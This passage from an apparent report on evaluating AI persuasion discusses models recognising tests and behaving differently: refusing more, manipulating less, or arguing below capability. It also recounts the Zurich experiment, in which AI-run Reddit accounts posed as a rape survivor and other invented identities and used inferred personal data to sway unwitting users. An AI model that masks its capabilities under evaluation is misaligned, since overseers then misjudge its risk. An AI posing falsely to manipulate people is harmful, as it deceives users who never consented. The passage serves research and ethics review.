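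Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, as GPT-6 Astra may have done in the UK's hacking exercises. Many persuasion tests are easy to recognise because they include things rarely seen with real users, such as a secret codeword or exactly three rounds of polite disagreement about whether mass murder is acceptable. A model that suspects a test might refuse a request it would otherwise accept, or use fewer manipulative tactics, which would make its propensity look lower than it is. It might also argue less well than it can, which would make its efficacy look lower too.

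It is unclear how much this distorts persuasion scores. Rerunning real conversations should reduce the problem, because the messages come from people who wanted help. Using human participants helps only partly, because a model can still recognise an experiment from its instructions.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Testing manipulation on people who don't know about the test is the most realistic method and the hardest to justify. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich did this on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI had used in its early tests. Over several months, they posted more than 1,700 comments from more than a dozen AI-run accounts, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. They told the forum's moderators only afterwards, in March 2025.

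The accounts used invented identities, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second model guessed each target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

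According to iAfrica, a draft of the results claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, based on how often people marked their view as changed. Linch notes that this put the accounts at about the 98th percentile of forum users, whereas OpenAI's raters had put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile in its offline test on the same forum. Offline tests might underestimate persuasion, but the Zurich accounts could also lie about who they were and use personal data, and the two tests measured different things. The comparison can't show how much each factor contributed to the gap.

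The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and said they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to take part. They also said, in a statement that AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces, that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without asking the ethics committee again. They cited OpenAI's test, which used a downloaded copy of the forum, as a more ethical design. OpenAI's design was more ethical, but it couldn't measure whether anyone on the forum changed their mind.

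The university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and given non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee now plans to conduct stricter reviews and to consult online communities before experiments on their platforms.

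Velez and colleagues found a more acceptable compromise, in which participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but not which subject the chatbot would argue about. The warning may have made them more guarded, and the chatbot argued about a fairly mild subject without posing as a fellow victim. Such an experiment can measure how a company might discreetly influence its users, but not how a fraudster with a false identity might influence someone who had no warning.
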